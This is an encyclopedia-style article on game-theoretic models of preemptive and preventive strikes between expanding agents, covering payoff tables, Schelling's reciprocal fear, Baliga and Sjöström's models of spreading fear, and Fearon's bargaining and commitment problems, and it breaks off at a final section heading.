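# Preemptive strikes between expanding agents in game theory

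## The basic games and what counts as striking first

A preemptive strike is an attack that one side makes because it expects the other to attack soon and gains by moving first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has been used to study such strikes since the 1950s, at first between states with nuclear weapons and later between civilizations in space and between artificial agents. Much of this work concerns expanding agents, which are states, civilizations or artificial systems whose resources or territory grow. Growth brings agents within reach of one another and can change which is stronger.

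Two farming settlements, North and South, lie at opposite ends of a long valley, and each clears new land every year. For a century they were too far apart to affect each other, but this year each has guns that can reach the other's town. Each must decide whether to fire or hold fire before it learns what the other has chosen.

The two players, North and South, each choose to hold or strike, so the season can end in four ways. A payoff is a number for how much a player values one of those endings, including any concern it has for the other side's people. A dominant strategy is a move that gives a player a higher payoff than its other move, whatever the other player does. An equilibrium is a pair of moves, one for each player, where neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

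### Three payoff tables

All the games below use four letters for payoffs. R (reward) is what each side gets if both hold, and P (punishment) is what each gets if both strike. If only one side strikes, the striker gets T (temptation) and the side that held gets S (the "sucker's" payoff). Each cell lists North's payoff first.

If a side that strikes alone takes the whole valley, and a war between two strikers leaves both sides surviving but poor, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor tempts two robbers to inform on each other.

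| | South holds | South strikes |
|---|---|---|
| North holds | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| North strikes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South is going to hold, North gets 3 by holding and 5 by striking. If South is going to strike, North gets 0 by holding and 1 by striking. Striking is better in both cases, so it is North's dominant strategy and, by the same reasoning, South's. Both strike and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held. Mutual striking is the only equilibrium, and a side that switched to holding would drop from 1 to 0. North can reason this way without knowing South's payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes. Nor does it need to suspect South of anything, because with these payoffs striking is better even against a neighbour who is certain to stay peaceful.

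The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a player in this position a "foul-dealer". His example is disarmament where there is no government. Everyone gains if all disarm, but a lone holdout can subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that every ordinary two-player prisoner's dilemma has this feature, since S is lower than P.

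If war ruins part of the land even for a winner, and peaceful neighbours trade, then striking alone is worth less than peace. Swapping the 5 and the 3, so that peace is worth 5 and striking alone is worth 3, turns the game into an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

| | South holds | South strikes |
|---|---|---|
| North holds | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| North strikes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither move is dominant here. North should hold if South will hold and strike if South will strike, so mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria, and both sides prefer restraint. North's best move depends on p, the probability it assigns to a strike by South. Holding is worth 5(1 − p) on average, and striking is worth 3(1 − p) + p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, so North should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than twice as likely as not.

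That comfortable margin depends on the payoffs chosen. If the payoff of a lone strike rises from 3 to 4.5, still below the payoff of peace, the threshold drops to 1/3, and a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or not would now attack. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant when it is the safer one to play under that kind of uncertainty. In a symmetric assurance game, mutual attack is risk-dominant whenever T + P is greater than R + S, so attacking can be the safer choice even when both sides agree that peace is the best outcome.

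Under the more cautious "maximin" rule, a player compares only the worst result of each move. Such a player will strike in every assurance game, because the worst result of holding is S, the lowest payoff in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects that this rule belongs to games in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. In an assurance game, a player may be happy to see the other do well.

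In the last table, the guns are so destructive that if both sides fire, both lose everything. A side that holds its fire when attacked loses its outer fields but survives. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| | South holds | South strikes |
|---|---|---|
| North holds | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| North strikes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

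North should now do the opposite of what South does. Striking brings 5 instead of 3 if South holds, but holding brings 1 instead of 0 if South strikes. In two equilibria, one side strikes and the other holds, and each side prefers to be the striker. In a third, each side chooses at random and strikes with probability 2/3. Both then strike with probability 4/9, and the average payoff to each is 5/3, less than the 3 each would get if both held.

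A greater fear of attack gives a player more reason to strike in the assurance game but less reason in chicken. With these numbers, a player that thinks an attack is more than two-thirds likely should strike in the assurance game and hold in chicken. Anyone who argues "they may be about to attack, so we should attack first" is assuming, usually without saying so, that the game is not chicken.

Biologists know chicken as the hawk-dove game, and their version shows how it differs from the prisoner's dilemma. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. If both give way, they share it and get V/2 each. If only one fights, it gets V and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets (V − C)/2 on average, where C is the cost of losing the fight. Let V be 4. If C is 6, a fight is worth −1, which is worse than giving way, and the game is chicken. If C is 2, a fight is worth 1, so fighting is dominant and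 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Which game the animals play depends on the cost of a fight relative to the prize, and both are likely to change for agents whose territory is growing.

Two payoff differences distinguish the three games by an agent's motive for striking. T − R is what the agent gains by striking a neighbour that would not have attacked. P − S is what it saves by striking when the neighbour is going to strike anyway.

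| Game | Gain from a peaceful neighbour (T − R) | Saving against an attacker (P − S) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 |
| Assurance game | −2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 2 | −1 |

### Preemption, prevention and attacks for gain

Strategists also sort attacks by motive. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" loosely, for almost any attack meant to forestall a threat. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND monograph by Karl Mueller and co-authors, returns to the older usage. A state preempts when it believes an attack is coming and wants to strike first rather than second. It launches a preventive strike when it wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the balance of strength to move against it.

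Their standard example of preemption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which opened the Six-Day War. They call it arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. Preventive attacks are less rare, and the monograph's examples include Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. A war can also have both motives. In 1914 German leaders believed that Russia was industrializing so fast that it would soon be too strong to defeat, which gave them a preventive reason for war. Once the July crisis began, the common belief that attacking armies would overwhelm defenders gave Germany, Russia and France a preemptive reason as well. RAND adds that the Germans had overestimated Russia's growth, so even a mistaken forecast of decline can start a war.

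To preempt well, a government must judge the other side's present intentions, since the forces that matter already exist. Justifying a preventive strike requires forecasting strengths years ahead, which is much less reliable, though the government may need only a general belief about how rivals behave once they are strong.

Preemptive and preventive strikes both differ from an attack for gain, which RAND calls opportunistic aggression. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to cripple American power in the Pacific before the United States could interfere with Japan's planned conquest of Southeast Asia. The timing was anticipatory, but the purpose was conquest. One useful test is whether the attacker would have left the target alone if it had been certain that the target would never attack, now or later. If so, the strike was preemptive or preventive. Otherwise, the attacker was after something the target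 had.

This test matches the tables, with one exception. An attack for gain requires T to exceed R, as in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. A purely preemptive strike occurs in the assurance game, where R exceeds T and the only reason to attack is the saving P − S. Because both sides move at once in these tables, the benefit of going first appears only as that gap between P and S. The exception is the preventive strike, which no single table shows because it depends on comparing this year's payoffs with those of some later year, when the other side will have grown.

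The US Department of Defense's definition of a preemptive strike required "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent attack. RAND considers that too narrow for analysis, and it is clearly too narrow for game theory, where players act on probabilities. A strike against an attack that is only likely still counts as preemptive, though it may be a mistake.

### One meeting or many

All three tables describe a one-shot game, in which the players choose once and never meet again. In a repeated game they choose many times, and each can respond to what the other did before. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, tested whether people would learn to reach a game's Nash equilibrium. They had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not always defect. John Nash commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single game.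 He also distinguished games with a known last round from games in which another round is always possible.

Theorists add up payoffs over a game of the second sort using a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. A steady payoff of 3 per period is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 when δ is 0.9 and 6 when δ is 0.5. Nash saw that δ can represent either impatience, like an interest rate, or a fixed chance that the game continues, and that the totals are the same either way. Under the second reading, a δ of 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance that the game ends after each round.

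An expanding agent's payoffs grow over time. If North's harvest under peace rises by 5 per cent a year, δ in the formula becomes 0.9 × 1.05, and the stream, worth 30 without growth, is worth about 55. Growth gives future payoffs more weight, and if it outpaces discounting, their sum is infinite.

### What a strike adds to ordinary defection

Defection does little harm in the textbook examples. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill and Rose each own a cap in the colour the other would prefer. Each would do best to keep their own cap and receive the other's, so neither gives, and they miss an exchange that would have benefited both. They still have their caps, though, and can try again the next day.

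A strike may leave no such opening. It can be irreversible, whereas a settlement that holds this year can still strike next year. RAND similarly argues that the further off an enemy's attack is, the weaker the case for preempting it now, because the option will still be there later if matters do not improve. That option remains only if the other side has not struck first.

A strike can also remove the other player. Theorists of the repeated prisoner's dilemma often require R to be at least the average of T and S, because otherwise two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. The condition makes sense for caps and trade, but players can't take turns destroying each other. A destroyed target also can't punish the striker, and even a surviving one may have nothing left to fight with.

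The games also differ in how much they change who holds the resources afterwards. Someone who defects in a trade keeps one cap, and the next trade starts from much the same position. If North wins, it farms the whole valley every year from then on and meets its next rival with twice the land.

Real strikes have these features to different degrees. The Osirak raid destroyed a facility, but Iraq survived as a state. In 1967 Israel crippled its neighbours' air forces and took the Sinai peninsula, the Golan Heights and the West Bank, but every state involved survived. The American invasion of Grenada in 1983, which RAND also treats as a preventive case, replaced the government.

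When a strike decides everything that comes after it, the 5 for striking alone must represent the discounted value of a settlement's whole future without a neighbour, rather than one season's harvest. The 3 for mutual restraint must likewise represent a future in which the neighbour is still there, still growing and still armed. Choosing these payoffs requires assumptions about that future, and much of the disagreement about whether to strike is a disagreement about which payoffs to use.

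### From Hobbes to Schelling and after

Hobbes gave this reasoning in *Leviathan* (1651), long before anyone expressed it mathematically. He claimed that people are roughly equal in the power to harm, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or with allies. Without a common power over them, those who want the same thing become enemies, and each knows it. Because of this distrust, he wrote, there is "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation", by which he meant mastering others until no power remains that could endanger him. He listed three causes of quarrel: competition, which leads men to attack for gain; diffidence (distrust), which leads them to attack for safety; and glory, which leads them to attack for reputation.

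He also argued that even people who would gladly live within modest bounds must expand. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires, and those who only defend themselves while the conquerors grow will not last. This is closer to prevention than to preemption, because the danger is what the neighbour will become.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the modern analysis of the fear of attack in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two rational players could become "victims of the logic" of their own expectations. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Writers now call it a Hobbesian trap when two sides that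 both prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will.

In the chapter on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observed that the problem is not limited to burglars or superpowers. Business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the joint funds face the same payoffs. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) compared states without a world government to the hunters in Rousseau's fable of the stag, who eat well only if all of them keep to the hunt. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* set the problem in space, where civilizations destroy whatever they detect. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the same games to artificial agents and to the states racing to build them.

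## How fear of attack makes peaceful agents strike

In an assurance game, neither North nor South gains by attacking a neighbour that intends to hold back. Schelling explained how a small doubt could lead them to attack anyway. Suppose there is some chance that South will attack by mistake, because a lookout takes a hunting party for raiders. That chance gives North a reason to attack first. South can work this out, so it now has to worry that North will attack out of fear as well as by mistake, which strengthens South's own reason to attack first. North can work that out too, and the danger rises again.

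This reasoning starts from doubt, so it could not begin if each side knew for certain that the other wanted peace and could not make a mistake. Even when there is a small doubt, it can fade after a few rounds instead of growing, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

Political scientists call the wider problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) points out that most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence. A state that arms out of fear therefore looks much like one that arms out of ambition.

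The argument dates back at least to ancient Greece. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) quotes a speech from Thucydides in which envoys from Corcyra ask Athens for help against Corinth. The envoys argued that Athens should act first because Sparta's fear of Athens would lead to war anyway. Meanwhile, Corinthian envoys scolded the Spartans for waiting while Athens grew stronger. Athens intervened, and war with Sparta followed.

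### How much fear is enough

In the following version of the valley, a surprise attack is ruinous for the side that suffers it.

| | South holds | South strikes |
|---|---|---|
| North holds | 4, 4 | −4, 3 |
| North strikes | 3, −4 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets 3 for attacking a peaceful neighbour and 4 for holding, so no agent here would attack for gain. But if the neighbour attacks, the agent gets −4 for holding and 1 for attacking too.

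Let p again be the probability that South strikes. For North, holding is worth 4(1 − p) − 4p, or 4 − 8p, and striking is worth 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. The two are equal when p is 1/6, so North should strike if it thinks p is higher than that. In the assurance game of the previous section, the threshold was 2/3.

An agent loses R − T = 1 if it strikes a neighbour that would have held, and P − S = 5 if it holds against a neighbour that strikes. The threshold is the loss from the needless strike divided by the sum of both losses, or 1/(1 + 5). It rises when peace is more valuable or a surprise attack is easier to survive.

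If North has no idea what South will do and sets p at 1/2, the expected payoff is 0 for holding and 2 for striking. Mutual attack is therefore risk-dominant, although it gives each side 1 and mutual peace would give each side 4. When players have different payoffs, theorists calculate how much each player would lose by abandoning an equilibrium alone, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Here the products are 1 × 1 for peace and 5 × 5 for war.

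The calculation turns p, the agent's belief about its neighbour, into a decision, but it doesn't determine what p should be. It is harder to say where a reasonable belief would come from.

### Why many authors choose the assurance game

John Rawls and David Gauthier both read Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that fear makes no difference in that game. In Hobbes's account, even people with modest wants attack, because they cannot tell whom they are facing. The prisoner's dilemma also gives everyone the same desire to attack, while Hobbes thought people differ in this.

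Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, bases his argument on the order of Hobbes's laws of nature. The second law requires people to give up their right to everything if others will do the same, and the third requires them to keep their agreements. Moehler concludes that people without a government mainly lack assurance. In his view, they are willing to lay down their arms but can't be sure that others will, and making them keep their word becomes a problem only once society exists. His payoffs are close to those above. Mutual peace is worth 4, defecting against a peaceful player 3, mutual defection 0, and staying peaceful against a defector −2, so players should defect if they think the other is more than one-third likely to defect.

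Schaefer and Sohn agree that trust is the central issue but find the assurance game too simple. It leaves out the conquerors whom Hobbes included. Its players also choose simultaneously and without communicating, whereas real people can talk, signal their intentions or wait to see what the other does. And because mutual peace is an equilibrium, the game alone gives no reason to expect war.

Jervis attributed the spiral of fear partly to leaders who do not understand it. Baliga and Sjöström grant that if both governments knew they were in a stag hunt, it would be hard to see why rational leaders could not simply refrain from attacking. In their own explanation, even rational leaders may attack because they do not know one another's payoffs. I find no better answer to Schaefer and Sohn's last objection, and most later models of fear rely on some version of this explanation.

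The choice of game also affects policy. During the Cold War, people who blamed mutual distrust wanted the United States to reassure the Soviet Union, while those who blamed Soviet ambition wanted toughness. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they assume distrust rather than prove it. They add that a large advantage from moving first can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance is useless. Fear can also lead to restraint. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) derives the game from a dispute over a resource between cautious players. Expecting an attack makes these players more aggressive if conflict would do them little harm and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes them back down, as in chicken.

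### How fear spreads through a population

Suppose many settlements lie along the valley, and each faces one neighbour it knows nothing about. A tenth of them will strike no matter what they expect their neighbour to do. The others are more likely to strike the more strikers they think there are.

Suppose the share of agents that strike is always 10 percentage points higher than the share that agents expect to strike. If they expect nobody to strike, 10 per cent do. If they foresee this and expect 10 per cent to strike, 20 per cent do. Foreseeing that raises the share to 30 per cent, and after ten steps every agent strikes.

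If the share is instead 0.1 plus half the expected share, the same steps give 10 per cent, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, and the total settles at 20 per cent, the solution of s = 0.1 + s/2. In general, if a share a strikes regardless and each expected striker adds b more, the total is a/(1 − b), as long as this is less than 1. With a at 0.1, half the population strikes when b is 0.8, and everyone does when b reaches 0.9.

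In Baliga and Sjöström's version, rules like these follow from payoffs. Each player has a private cost of striking, c, which may be financial, political or moral. Peace is worth 0 to both. A player that strikes loses c, and gains µ if the other side holds. A player that holds while the other strikes loses d. If the other side strikes with probability p, striking is worth (1 − p)µ − c and holding is worth −pd, so a player strikes if c is less than µ + p(d − µ).

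Let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 10, and let µ be 1. The 10 per cent of players with costs below 1 are real aggressors, who would attack even a peaceful neighbour. If d is 6, the milder rule applies and 20 per cent of players strike, but if d is 11, the harsher rule applies and everyone strikes, even though the share of real aggressors is the same. The difference arises because when d is 6, the 40 per cent of players with costs above 6 would hold back even if they were certain to be attacked, which stops the fear from spreading, whereas no player has a cost above 11.

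Aggressors can be much rarer than this. If µ is 0.01, only one player in a thousand would attack a peaceful neighbour. With d at 6, about 0.25 per cent of players strike. With d at 11, everyone still strikes, even though almost any two players who meet would both have preferred peace. Baliga and Sjöström proved this in 2004 for a game in which two countries decide whether to arm. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain however rare truly aggressive governments are.

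The main requirement is called the multiplier condition. F(c) is the share of players whose cost of arming is below c, and d is the loss from being unarmed when the opponent arms. The condition is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c. A player with cost c who expects everyone with a lower cost to arm expects to lose F(c) × d by not arming. If the condition is true, that loss is at least the cost of arming, so the player arms too, and so does the player with the next higher cost.

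The condition fails when players with low costs are scarce. Suppose d is still 11 and µ is still 1, but the share of players with costs below c is (c/10)², so that only 1 per cent are real aggressors and most players have high costs of arming. In one equilibrium, about 1.3 per cent arm. Universal arming is still an equilibrium, but the reasoning no longer makes it inevitable. The condition also fails if each side already knows the other's costs fairly well, and the spread cannot start if even one side's preferences are public.

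The alarming result depends on wide uncertainty and on a fair number of players who only slightly prefer peace. An even spread of costs provides both, but it is a convenient assumption that nobody has measured. The result depends on how costs are distributed across the population. Baliga and Sjöström note that risk dominance plays no part in it.

### Whether peaceful agents can recognize one another

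A 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd has only two kinds of state, greedy ones that want war and security seekers that want peace. Baliga and Sjöström explain that fear cannot spread from one type to the next in this model because there are no types in between. With the payoffs in the table above, a security seeker has reason to strike only if the chance of attack exceeds one in six. If one state in twenty is greedy, all the security seekers can safely hold.

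Kydd also let his states meet over several periods, so a state's initial level of arming can reveal what kind of state it is. Light arming is good evidence of peaceful aims if a greedy state would lose too much by copying it. But if a greedy state could wait and arm later without losing much, a state's neighbours learn very little from its early restraint.

Governments probably differ by degree, as Baliga and Sjöström assume, rather than forming two distinct groups. But they also watch one another for years before they fight, which a model with a single decision leaves out. In Kydd's model, states have time to learn about each other, and whether they learn the truth depends on how much a state loses by giving a false impression.

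Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk alone carries information, even though every player wants the other to hold back and an aggressor therefore has as much reason as anyone to claim to be peaceful. They divide players into the very tough, the fairly tough, and the normal. The very tough have the lowest costs of arming and include all the real aggressors. Before deciding whether to arm, both players announce "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same time. Fairly tough players say Hawk and everyone else says Dove.

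| Messages | What the players then do |
|---|---|
| Both say Hawk | Both hold |
| One says Hawk, one says Dove | Both arm |
| Both say Dove | Normal players hold, very tough players arm |

Fairly tough players care most about matching the other side's action, and they say Hawk because it guarantees that they will know what the other side will do. If both players say Hawk, neither needs to arm, because a real aggressor would have said Dove. Very tough players say Dove in the hope of catching a normal player unarmed. Normal players say Dove because saying Hawk would draw them into more arms races. They can trust another player who says Dove as long as very tough players are rare, because the fairly tough players, through whom fear would have spread, have said Hawk.

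When costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, d is 11 and one player in a thousand is a real aggressor, everyone arms if nobody can talk. If players can talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that about 8.5 per cent of them are very tough, 1 per cent fairly tough and 90 per cent normal, and that about 82 per cent of meetings end in peace. Talk therefore helps a lot, but aggressors would have to be even rarer for it to make peace nearly certain.

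Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of all three types of player. Hitler was a very tough player sending the message "Dove" when he agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it, much as a fairly tough player would. These labels are easy to assign after the fact, so the cases illustrate the equilibrium but don't test it.

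There is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what the other says. Talk can't repair a faulty warning system, the source of danger in Schelling's formal model. Talk also requires a shared language, which civilizations that meet in space may not have.

### How a provocateur makes use of fear

Talk by someone other than the two leaders can make conflict more likely. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an extremist on one side who openly wants that side to attack. Unlike the other side, he knows how much his own leader would lose by attacking, but he can only make a public gesture. The paper's real example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to set off the Second Intifada.

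Adding an extremist to North changes the earlier example, in which d is 6, µ is 1 and each side strikes 20 per cent of the time. The extremist makes a gesture only when it will change North's decision, which happens here when North's cost is between about 2.2 and 4. South understands this, so it takes the gesture as proof that North is about to attack and strikes unless its own cost is above 6. North then faces a 60 per cent chance of attack and strikes out of fear, though it would have held back without the extremist.

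The extremist also does harm when he stays silent, because South then learns that North is not a waverer. North must be either firmly peaceful or so aggressive that it needs no encouragement, and ruling out the waverers makes the aggressive type more likely. After a silence, North strikes about 26 per cent of the time and South about 23 per cent. Across both cases, gesture and silence, the extremist lowers the chance of peace from 64 per cent to about 46 per cent.

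Neither leader can safely be the only one to ignore the provocateur, because each expects the other to react. Agreeing to ignore him is also hard, since a leader who planned to attack would propose the same agreement. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who lets a provocation pass may look weak at home and lose office.

These effects depend on fear making players more aggressive. In a game like chicken, where fear makes players back down, a pacifist has influence but a provocateur does not. A peace rally in North makes South bolder, so North backs down even if it would otherwise have attacked.

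### When more weapons make peace safer

In the models so far, each player has a private cost of fighting. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion with players who are uncertain about the value of peace. Two groups benefit from peace in every period until one of them attacks, and war then gives each a fixed payoff. Each group has its own very accurate but imperfect estimate of what peace is worth in the current period.

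A group whose estimate is just good enough to justify peace cannot tell whether the other group's estimate is slightly higher or slightly lower, so it must treat an attack as about as likely as not. At those odds, players choose the risk-dominant action, so peace survives only if it is risk-dominant. This holds even as the errors in the estimates shrink toward zero.

R now stands for the value of lasting peace, and the other letters keep their meanings from above. Groups that know each other's situation exactly can keep the peace whenever R is at least T. With the small doubt, they can do so only if R exceeds T + P − S. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call T − R the predatory motive and P − S the preemptive motive. The preemptive motive affects whether peace is possible only when there is some doubt, however slight.

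More weapons on both sides make every kind of war worse, so the payoffs from attacking first (T), from both sides attacking (P) and from being caught by surprise (S) all fall. A lower T makes peace safer because an attacker has less to gain, and the usual case for deterrence rests on this effect alone. But if S falls much faster than P, each side has more to fear from a surprise attack, and peace can become harder to keep. In the invented payoffs below, lasting peace is worth 6.

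| Weapons on both sides | T | P | S | T + P − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears | 3 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Automatic rifles | 2 | 0 | −6 | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | −19 | −20 | −21 | −18 |

T is below 6 in every row, so peace is always possible when agents have exact knowledge. With a small doubt, peace survives between agents armed with spears or nuclear weapons, but not between agents armed with rifles, because rifles give the largest advantage to whoever fires first. With enough nuclear weapons, both sides are ruined no matter who starts, so striking first gains little.

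Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer this to reconcile the common beliefs that nuclear weapons helped prevent direct fighting in the Cold War and that semi-automatic weapons contribute to civil wars in Africa. These beliefs motivated the model but are not a test of it. The result for nuclear weapons assumes that neither side can destroy the other's arsenal in a first attack. If one side could, S would be far below T and there would again be a reason to strike first.

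Unequal strength can also either encourage or discourage attack. When both sides have exact knowledge, it only gives the stronger side a reason to attack for gain. When they are in doubt, it can also calm both sides, because the stronger has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker gains little by launching one. Unequal groups can sometimes stay at peace where equal groups would fight, but only if the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make conquest unattractive.

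A promise of peacekeepers works in much the same way. If they will arrive late, the promise makes an attack more tempting because they would cut short the war that would have punished the attacker. It also makes a surprise attack less harmful to the victim, which can matter more than the added temptation when the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse.

Knowing more about each other's weapons can make two countries less safe. Baliga and Sjöström describe a case in which inspections cause a war. A small country may or may not have built a weapon, and it doesn't know whether the large country watching it is greedy or fearful. Suppose a greedy neighbour attacks if the probability of a weapon is below 30 per cent, and a fearful one attacks if it is 50 per cent or higher. A secret programme with a 40 per cent chance of success then deters both. If inspectors publish the truth, a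 greedy neighbour will attack if there is no weapon, and a fearful one will attack if there is. Baliga and Sjöström apply this to Saddam Hussein, who concealed his weapons when he had them and later concealed that he had none.

### Defensive attack in the laboratory

In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic tested whether people will attack when they have nothing to gain except safety. Two anonymous players each see a red button on a computer screen for a limited time. If neither presses it, both get the highest payoff in the game. A player who presses it reduces their own payoff, reduces the other player's by more, and stops the other player from pressing. The game is played once, so nobody can build a reputation or take revenge.

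These rules create an assurance game. Pressing the button always costs the presser money, and the only benefit is disabling the other player's button, so greed cannot explain it. Simunovic reports that "a significant portion" of people pressed anyway.

She also divided participants into minimal groups, which are formed on a trivial basis for an experiment. People usually judge members of their own group to be kinder and more helpful, so she expected participants to attack outsiders more often, but they attacked members of both groups equally often. Hostility towards outsiders therefore does not seem necessary for this kind of attack, though groups with a real history of conflict might behave differently.

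Fear is the obvious reason to press the button, but some people may press it out of spite, curiosity or boredom. Comparing the game with a version in which only one player has a button would help separate fear from the other motives, because that player has no attack to fear.

Simunovic considers the fear unreasonable because neither player has an incentive to attack, which is true if each is sure that the other won't. But if a player loses a tenth as much by attacking as by being attacked, attacking at once is the better choice whenever the chance that the other will attack is above one in ten. If enough people attack without good reason, a player who knows this is justified in attacking first.

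## When first-strike advantage or unequal growth rules out a deal

In the games so far, North and South can only hold or strike. Real neighbours can also bargain, and they have reason to because war destroys things they both want. If both expect a war to leave North with two-thirds of the valley, they could draw the border there without burning any fields. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, described the central puzzle about war as why states still fight despite such losses. An explanation of a war between rational governments must show both what one of them stood to gain from fighting and what kept them from a settlement that both would have preferred.

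### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each player. Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each between $30 and $70 leaves both better off than fighting. This bargaining range is $40 wide because fighting would cost the players $40 in total.

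More generally, let the disputed good be worth 1, let p be the probability that side A wins a war, and let cA and cB be the losses that war inflicts on each side. Fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers a deal if its share x is above p − cA, and B prefers the deal if x is below p + cB. The range of deals that both prefer to war is cA + cB wide, so it exists whenever war inflicts any loss. A stronger side can demand a larger share, but being stronger does not by itself give it a reason to fight.

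Fearon's result assumes that neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share. It also assumes that the two sides can divide what they are disputing, which may seem impossible if the dispute is about who sits on a throne. Fearon replies that governments can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

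Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a bargaining range exists even when the good can't be divided. The two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses from fighting. But nothing obliges the loser to accept the result.

Disagreement about the odds can also prevent a deal. If both players in Fearon's example are certain of victory, each demands at least $80. Rational players could in principle compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength. Revealing the truth may also be dangerous. For example, a side that proves it could win by a surprise attack gives its opponent a chance to prepare.

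Powell doubts that hidden information explains every war, because governments that learn the truth about an opponent do not always find an acceptable deal. Britain, for example, became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it learned more about his aims during the 1930s. In long civil wars, both sides usually know each other well after a few years, yet they keep fighting. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's obstacles are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

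### When striking first improves the odds

Fearon compares preemption to a standoff between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face him in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, though, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to reach a deal they would both prefer because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

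Suppose a player who attacks first in the $100 example wins with probability 0.6. Attacking is now worth $40, so each player needs at least $40 from a deal to leave the other alone, and the range shrinks to between $40 and $60. If the attacker wins with probability 0.7, only an even split satisfies both players. At 0.8, each player needs at least $60, so no division of the $100 satisfies both.

In general, let A's probability of winning be f if it attacks first and w if B does. A will keep to a deal only if its share is at least f − cA, and B will keep to it only if A's share is at most w + cB. No share meets both conditions, and so no deal can hold, when the first-strike advantage, f − w, is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war, cA + cB.

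Powell points out that both sides would still prefer some deals to war. For example, an even split gives each player $50, while fighting on equal terms gives each $30. But when the first-strike advantage is large, no deal will hold without someone to enforce it.

These figures also give the payoff tables for single meetings. If the players split the money evenly and have even chances when both attack at once, the payoffs in dollars are as follows.

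| Chance that a lone attacker wins | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 20 | Assurance game |
| 0.65 | 45 | 50 | 30 | 15 | Assurance game, mutual attack risk-dominant |
| 0.8 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the middle row, a deal would hold between players who trusted each other. But because mutual attack is risk-dominant, a small doubt of the kind Chassang and Padro i Miquel studied would be enough to cause a war. In this example, that risk arises once the first-strike advantage passes half the combined costs of war, well before the advantage rules out a deal altogether.

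Fearon gives fear a smaller role. He thinks it far-fetched that two governments in a stag hunt would fail to coordinate, because they could talk. That is reasonable if they know each other's payoffs, but Baliga and Sjöström's models show that coordination can fail badly when they don't.

The rule also depends on what "the attacker has the advantage" means. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of acceptable deals narrows, but Fearon finds no commitment problem. If new weapons make stalemate less likely and both total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes a bigger gamble, and governments that care most about survival may be more willing to make a deal.

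### How rare preemptive wars are

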